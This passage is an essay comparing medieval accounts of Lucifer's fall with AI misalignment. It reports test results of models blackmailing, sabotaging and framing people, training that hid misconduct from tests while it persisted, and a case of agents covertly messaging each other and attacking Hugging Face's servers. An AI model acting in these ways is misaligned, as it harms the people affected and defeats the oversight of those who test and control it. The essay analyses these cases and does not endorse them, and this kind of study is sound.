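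If Kutasov and colleagues are right, no reward had encouraged blackmail, and the model's abilities were sound, since blackmail takes some planning. The text the model was first trained on included much science fiction about AIs that turn on people, and they think it most likely learned from these stories how an AI in one behaves.

To close the gap, they first had Claude generate scenarios very similar to the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to act unethically. Training on these transcripts reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

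Next, while generating the transcripts, they gave the model extra instructions that prompted it to reflect on its values, and they removed these instructions before training. The assistant still declined every time but now discussed why. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set lowered it to about 1%.

The most efficient method used examples that barely resembled the tests. In these examples, a human user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice that follows its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate of misconduct rose to 19%.

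The model that had learned from advice also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on the test-like scenarios alone reduced misconduct on the tests but not on audits the researchers had kept separate. Kutasov and colleagues consider this dangerous because the tests stop detecting a problem that is still there.

The contrast between 15% and 3% is striking because the actions in the two sets were equally correct, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. The best of the added instructions also told the model to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans, so the transcripts differed in content as well as in depth. Training on explanations that the model writes out for a reader changed its conduct, but this doesn't establish that the model acts on the reasons it gives. Kutasov and colleagues say they lack a full account of why their methods work.

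### How far good training carries

They also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a separate run the benefits of such training lasted through further reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results for a similar technique. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model worse in settings close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later reasoning training. Whether the documents described good or bad AIs made little difference on realistic conversations and agent tasks.

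The two companies used different models, documents and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues had warned that other laboratories might not be able to reproduce their results. Given both sets of findings, it is hard to predict a model's behavior in other settings from the content of its training alone.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery of the user. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But public benchmarks already existed for all of these failures, so the agents knew what to look for. The designers of the CoinRun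 agent would have had no such benchmark until someone thought of testing the agent with the coin moved.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (evhub, 2025) judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was assessing training in practice, where nobody can guarantee that every reward and document is sound, so we can't infer from this assessment how a system with a correct specification and clean data would turn out.

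Lindsey's team wants to trace unwanted behavior to its causes inside the model, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Shah and colleagues had suggested using this kind of research during training to select models that produce good outputs for good reasons, but they added that this might produce a model that also deceives researchers who inspect its internals.

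## What the fallen angel does and does not show about AI systems

Lucifer is a tempting example for anyone who worries about AI, because he had a good maker and a good start and still went wrong, but few writers have compared his fall with the failures of AI systems. Most who bring angels into the subject are interested in something else. The philosopher Jagannathan (2024), in *On angels, demons, and artificial intelligence*, uses Aquinas's angels to argue that language models are not intelligent. In a later essay, partly reprinted as Anglican Ink's *Demonic possession and artificial intelligence*, Jagannathan finds demons less relevant to AI than angels, and turns to how demons were thought to manipulate people. Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, compares groups of AI agents with the Watchers, two hundred angels in an ancient Jewish book who swear an oath together before they sin.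 Grinbaum asks how people turn the slow formation of a group into a story with a beginning, rather than why a good angel would sin.

### A system that steals pears

An argument posted online in 2026 comes closer to the puzzle of the first sin. It starts from Augustine's *Confessions*, where he recalls stealing pears with friends as a teenager. He wasn't hungry and threw the pears away, and he says he loved the wrongdoing itself. A dog may steal a pear, but only because it wants the pear. To steal because stealing is wrong, an agent has to know what is good, recognise that something is forbidden and want it for that reason.

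The author thinks that an AI system far more intelligent than any human might choose evil even if engineers got everything right and it deceived nobody, did not hoard resources and loved the good for its own sake, because a sufficiently intelligent agent can examine its values, resent them and enjoy violating them. Better goals would not remove this danger, since it comes from agency itself. The author does not think that present systems have this kind of agency, but expects companies to keep building more capable ones.

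The obvious objection is that a system that did this was never aligned. The author replies that this makes alignment unfalsifiable. If we call a system aligned when it behaves well and say it never was when it behaves badly, we learn nothing from the word before we switch the system on. The author admits that the pears argument is unfalsifiable too, since no evidence about an agent's values could rule out its choosing against them.

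Anselm's account suggests a better reply to the objection. His devil had justice and then abandoned it, so he was once good. In the same way, a system might be aligned on Monday and misaligned on Tuesday, but only if something changed in between. Engineers normally stop adjusting a network's parameters before they release it, so if it misbehaves on Tuesday, what changed is its input, which includes any notes it has kept from earlier work. Given the same input on Monday, it would already have misbehaved. Engineers can therefore check the claim that it was never fully aligned by restoring the system as it was on Monday and giving it Tuesday's input.

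Augustine's theft is also a poor model for an unfallen creature, because he describes his soul as already depraved at the time. He also doubted that he had loved evil for its own sake. Later in the same book, he suggests that he was perversely imitating God's power by doing what was forbidden and going unpunished. This is close to Anselm's devil, who wanted his will to be subject to nobody. None of the main medieval accounts has the devil choosing evil simply because it is evil. They support the weaker claim that a good agent might pursue a real good in the wrong way. That should worry engineers more, since it doesn't require a system to take pleasure in wrongdoing.

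The author adds that Augustine might not have stolen the pears if he had been alone, and that many copies of an AI system may work together. Grinbaum describes a 2026 case in which OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of agents that were supposed to work separately, but the agents found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent, asked by others to risk its own run for the group, wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." The case shows that a group can change what its members do, but nobody had established that these agents were well aligned, so it does not show that well-aligned agents would go wrong together.

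One proposed standard is that before we switch on a system that could end the world, we should know that it could never do anything like Augustine's pear theft. We can't know this about any person, and we trust people anyway, but no single person could kill everyone. The size of the possible harm is a good reason to demand strong evidence, and perhaps a reason not to build the system at all, but it isn't evidence of how likely such an act is.

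### Does intelligence lead to goodness?

In a talk called *Playing God*, Micah Redding, a software developer who directs the Christian Transhumanist Association, takes nearly the opposite view, which he sums up as "intelligence itself is alignment." Many people who worry about AI accept the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. For example, a superintelligent system might want to turn the universe into paperclips. Redding argues that Catholic and Orthodox theology rejects this thesis, because the three persons of the Trinity share every action and so the highest intelligence has no divided aims. He also quotes the theologian David Bentley Hart, who holds that the better a rational will knows the good, the more it longs for it.

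Redding acknowledges that Satan looks like a counterexample, but replies that Satan is not a superintelligence and is more like a virus or a parasite. Redding cites the biblical scholar N. T. Wright, who calls Satan a sub-personal force, and Dante, whose Satan is a monster in a pit, trapped in ice that he freezes by beating his wings.

But Dante's monster is what the angel became, and the poem says he had once been beautiful. The medieval authors had to explain how the highest angel, with a flawless mind, turned into such a thing. If Satan never had a mind, there was no first sin to explain, and Redding has dropped the problem without solving it. Aquinas even held that the fallen angels kept all their natural knowledge, so his tradition does include a being who is both highly intelligent and evil. The idea of a parasite fits Augustine's view that evil can exist only in something good, but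 it doesn't explain how the first healthy host caught it.

Redding is right that these authors thought every will tends by nature towards some good. They disagreed about how far knowledge of the good determines what the will chooses. Scotus thought the will could refrain from choosing even what the intellect presented as best. So a Christian can reject the claim that goals and intelligence are unconnected and still think that a highly intelligent mind may choose badly.

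The idea that intelligence leads to goodness also faces a difficulty that doesn't depend on theology. It requires any sufficiently intelligent mind to have some way of learning moral truths, reliable enough for such minds to end up agreeing. *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value* reports that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds this implausible. Barta (2023), in *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence*, describes the reverse possibility, in which a mind learns so much that it decides there are no moral truths and gives up its benevolence. Nobody knows which would happen with a superintelligent system.

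Redding's advice draws on the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that an idea can spread either by appealing to people's reason or by disabling their reason. Redding concludes that engineers should not try to hard-code drives, which later generations of systems would lose, and should involve AI in relationships of reason, communication and trust. This may be good advice, and the recent experiments at Anthropic, in which examples with reasons worked better than examples without them, support it a little. But it doesn't follow from Redding's thesis that intelligence is already alignment. If that thesis were true, a sufficiently intelligent system would hardly need a careful upbringing.

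### Engineering a Gabriel

In *Build an Angel, Not a Demigod*, an essay first published in the Washington Post, Drexel recommends that AI companies aim for something like Gabriel, a being that is more intelligent and powerful than people but exists to serve them. One way to do this, Drexel suggests, could be to build in a version of the doctrine of original sin, so that the system distrusts its own apparently kind intentions. Drexel also suggests the Hindu idea of dharma, or rightful duty, as a check on systems that seek power.

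But Lucifer was an angel too. On Anselm's account he had the same nature and the same two wills as Gabriel, and they differed only in what they chose, so a design for an angel would fit either of them. Drexel wants Gabriel as he was after God had confirmed him in goodness and he could no longer fall, but engineers who knew how to do that to a system would already have solved the alignment problem.

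Self-suspicion would have helped some of the devils in the medieval accounts but not others. MacDonald's careless angel might have been saved by asking himself what he was leaving out. Anselm's devil already knew that he ought not to want what he wanted, so he would have learned nothing new by doubting his motives. A system trained to distrust itself might likewise catch its oversights but not a goal it pursued knowing that its designers objected.

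Drexel's evidence is mostly about people. Drexel argues that religious commitment does more than secular programmes to increase charitable giving and reduce reoffending and addiction, while professional ethicists behave no better than their colleagues. One study found that ethicists were slightly less likely to pay their conference registration fees. Drexel also cites working papers by Tim Hwang, who found that giving scripture to a model raised its scores for moral reasoning. But ethicists are good at moral reasoning, and if that doesn't improve their conduct, higher scores are weak evidence that scripture would improve a model's conduct.

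The Melbourne Anglican (2025) published a gloomier version of the theological comparison, in which AI already has something like original sin. Human writing reflects our fallen nature, so a model that learns from it will too. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever people want, and the people who write a model's ethical rules are sinners themselves. On this view, an AI system is more like a child of Adam, born into a world that had already gone wrong, than like Lucifer. This comparison fits language models better than the fallen angel does, because they learn from an enormous record of human behavior, including stories about murderous robots. But original sin can't explain why some versions of Claude misbehaved far more often than others, since the same sinful engineers trained them all on the same sinful writing.

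### Gaps that engineers can find

None of these writers goes through the medieval answers one at a time, so the comparisons from here to the discussion of freedom are not theirs.

Augustine told his readers not to look for an efficient cause of the first evil will, because it was a falling short. Some failures of AI systems also come from something missing in training, such as examples of a model acting through tools, or CoinRun levels with the coin in a different place. But Anthropic researchers found the first of these gaps by looking for a cause. Filling the gap made the failure much rarer in both cases, and an engineer who followed Augustine's advice would not have made either repair.

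Augustine is more helpful on how we recognise a gap. His example of the eye and the stone implies that we have to know what a thing ought to have before we can tell that something is missing. Someone who watched the CoinRun agent without knowing its purpose would think it ran very well and find nothing wrong. The fault appears only when we compare the agent with what its designers wanted, so an engineer who searches the network for a malfunctioning part may not find one.

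Augustine describes two men who are alike in everything and yet choose differently. Similarly, two networks can learn from the same examples and the same reward but behave differently on new inputs. The networks usually start from different random values. If engineers give both networks the same starting values, order of examples and later random numbers, they get the same network twice, apart from small differences in how computer chips round numbers. So when two networks diverge, engineers can look for an earlier difference between them, whereas Augustine denied that there was one between the men.

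### Rules a system can recite but does not follow

MacDonald's angel knew that God was the highest good but did not consider this when he decided what to do. Language models sometimes do something that looks similar. The language model Gopher, for example, asked what 6 was, against its instructions. A model may also explain well in conversation why blackmail is wrong and then threaten someone when handling a company's email.

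If the resemblance is real, the remedy is to remind the model of the rule when it is about to act, like handing the carpenter his ruler. Barnwell could only ask whether the adulterer was not thinking of the rule or was ignoring it. Engineers can investigate the same question about a model by running a scenario twice, once with a sentence that states the rule. If the misconduct stops when the rule is stated, the model could probably apply the rule but nothing in the original scenario had prompted it to. If the misconduct continues, they should look for another cause. The result could mislead, because the added sentence might work as a new order or make the scenario look like a test.

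But there may have been no lapse. The angel knew the rule and made the choice with the same mind. A network may have learned to write about ethics from one set of examples and to handle email from another, with little to connect the two. Haselager's *From Angels to Artificial Agents?* describes AI systems as combining high levels of reasoning, memory and pattern recognition with an absence of understanding. If that is right, a model that recites a rule doesn't know it as the angel did, or as an ethicist who skips the conference fee knows that he ought to pay. It would then need training in applying the rule, and a reminder might not be enough.

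### Two good objectives at once

Anselm's angel wanted happiness and justice, which are both good, and it could fall because the two could conflict. Engineers often give an AI system two good objectives as well, such as being helpful and being harmless. The system can usually satisfy both, but not when someone asks how to steal from a grocery store.

The result depends on how the engineers combine the objectives. Suppose, with invented figures, that they score each answer out of 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness, multiply the harmlessness score by a weight *w*, and add the two. Detailed advice on stealing gets 8 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and a polite refusal gets 1 and 9. The advice scores higher when 8 + 2*w* is greater than 1 + 9*w*, which is when *w* is less than 1. If the engineers set *w* at 2, the refusal scores higher, by 19 to 12. But if the helpfulness scale has no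 upper limit, harmful advice will still score higher when the request is important enough. An equally harmful answer worth 30 for helpfulness would outscore the refusal by 34 to 19.

On Anselm's account, justice restrains the will for happiness, so the angel should not take a forbidden good however large it is. An engineer could copy this by ruling out every answer that scores below 5 for harmlessness and then choosing the most helpful of the rest. The advice on stealing would then be rejected however helpful it was. The rule is only as good as the harmlessness scores, and it will sometimes block an answer that a sensible person would give. Still, it is closer to what Anselm meant by justice than Wood's economic model, in which the angel trades one good against another.

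Barta reaches a similar problem through a saying from the Gospel of Matthew, "No one can serve two masters." A system that has to maximise two quantities under physical limits generally can't have the most of both, so at some point gaining capability will mean losing some alignment. Barta treats this as the default assumption because one counterexample is enough to prove a conflict, while ruling one out would take a universal proof. This is an argument about who has the burden of proof, not about how probable the conflict is. Engineers could also accept a system that is less capable than it might have been. The parallel with the angel is imperfect, because Anselm thought that God later gave the loyal angels the good that the devil had grasped at, so they had to choose between two goods only for a time.

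### Too much of a good thing

Scotus's devil wanted real happiness but wanted it too much, too soon or by the wrong means. The agent trained in the game with monsters and shields resembles the first case, because it learned to pursue shields, which were useful, without learning when to stop.

But the agent is less like Scotus's Lucifer than like the half-made angel Scotus imagines, which cannot sin because it has no affection for justice. Lucifer could have held back but did not, whereas nothing in the description of the shield agent suggests that it could have. It therefore makes little sense to blame the agent, and the sensible response is to train it for longer rounds.

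Language models do hold back, by refusing requests, stopping when the user tells them to and giving unrequested warnings. Scotus would probably not count this as evidence of a will, because refusing is another inclination produced by training. In his view, having two inclinations does not amount to having a will if the stronger one always wins. This distinction may not matter to an engineer who wants moderate behavior.

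### Freedom, and what a network does with chance

Scotus's reservation points to the largest difference between the angel and an AI system. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software picks one using a random number. The parameters, the input and the random numbers together determine the output, so repeating all three produces the same output, apart from rounding differences between chips. This leaves no obvious place for libertarian freedom.

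Barnwell imagined God returning the devil 726 times to the state he was in before he chose. Engineers can do this with a language model. They restore the same parameters and the same input, draw new random numbers each time and count the outcomes. If the model has a 3% chance of writing a blackmail message, they should expect about 22 such messages in 726 rounds. Rogers denied that anyone could estimate such a probability for the devil, because his choice was unique. A model's choice can be repeated, and published rates of misconduct are estimates of this kind.

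The random number is no reason to call the model free either, because it comes from a separate part of the software and has nothing to do with what the model values. Critics of libertarianism said that the devil's choice was mere luck, but he could answer that he had acted for a reason. Luck is a fair description when a random number selects the one bad answer in thirty.

The best reply is that angelic freedom may never have been libertarian, as Rogers argues in Augustine's case. A compatibilist can say that a system acts freely if it acts on its own goals without being forced, even if someone else gave it those goals. Jagannathan would reject even this, because on the essay's reading of Aquinas a mind must set its own purposes, and a language model has none. But a system can fail without meeting that standard, since goal misgeneralisation requires only behavior that an observer could describe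 as pursuing a goal. If Jagannathan is right, an AI system cannot sin, but it can still misgeneralise, as the agent that ran past the coin did.

The pears argument's claim that no evidence about an agent's values could rule out a contrary choice depends on a libertarian view of the will. A network's parameters limit what it can do, and in principle someone could find those limits. In practice nobody can test every case, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 inputs of only 100 tokens. We may therefore be unable to show that a system would never do something terrible, but this would be because we don't know enough about a fixed mechanism, not because the system is free.

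### What the maker wanted

The theologians' God wanted creatures who were just by their own doing, and Anselm thought this required the risk of a fall. Engineers don't have this reason to accept the risk. An airline doesn't care whether its autopilot deserves credit for flying safely, and most users would prefer an AI system that couldn't betray them, if a company could build one.

Some engineers say they want more than this. According to The Boston Pilot's *Can AI be a tool for virtue?*, Anthropic wants its model Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" and hopes it may one day understand ethics better than people do. If virtue requires the real possibility of vice, as the title of the essay *Cyber Theology: Free Will and Perfect Alignment Cannot Coexist* implies, then Anthropic is taking the risk God took in making angels who could sin. Anselm would have disagreed with that title,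 since he held that the good angels are free although they can no longer sin. He thought they had to be able to sin only at the beginning, so that their goodness would be their own. An engineer who wants a wise and good system, and does not care whether it deserves praise, could try to skip that stage.

The theologian Peters (2025), in *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity*, thinks that only a self can be virtuous, and doubts that present designs will ever produce one. But Peters asks whether forcing a future system into alignment would amount to enslaving it, if it did have a self and goals of its own. That would depend on how the engineers aligned it. Overriding goals that a self already has looks like coercion, but giving a new system good goals from the start looks more like what God did in creating the angels with a good will, and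 few people think that he wronged them.

### A maker who makes mistakes

The puzzle of the first sin depends on a maker who is perfectly good and who made everything. Engineers are not perfectly good, and they don't make everything that shapes their systems. They write faulty tests, overlook cases and train their systems on text that strangers wrote for other purposes. Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, told Scientific American that the power of Anthropic's systems was "kind of outstripping their in-house wisdom." When one of those systems misbehaves, the first thing to suspect is a mistake by the people who built it, and that mistake, once found, usually explains the misbehavior.

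A defender of the comparison can point to games, where designers can be sure that they rewarded the right thing. In CoinRun, as in the angel's case, the objective was correct but the agent did not end up with it. The two cases otherwise differ. CoinRun's designers chose where to put the coin, and the agent began as a set of random numbers, so it had no earlier good state to fall from. Its good behavior during training was not evidence of a good nature, because it could behave that way without having learned the objective.

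Lucifer's fall is an article of faith, so it can't serve as evidence about machines or support the argument that if even God's creature went wrong, ours certainly will. Even a reader who believes in the fall would have to show that AI systems share whatever made it possible. For most of the theologians that was free will, which present systems do not obviously have. The experiments with coins, shields and blackmail are much better evidence that a carefully built system can go wrong, and they don't depend on the story of the fall.

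Applying the story to AI can also do harm, because the theologians who told it were trying to show that the maker was not to blame. Grinbaum notes that press reports of the Hugging Face attack described hundreds of agents as a single "rogue" collective, and warns that once people blame such a character, the people who designed, deployed and supervised the agents receive less scrutiny. Blame can be shared, since a parent may be partly to blame for what a grown child does without the child being innocent, but an AI system can share blame only if it can itself be at fault. Until someone shows that it can, the responsibility stays with the people who built it and put it to work.
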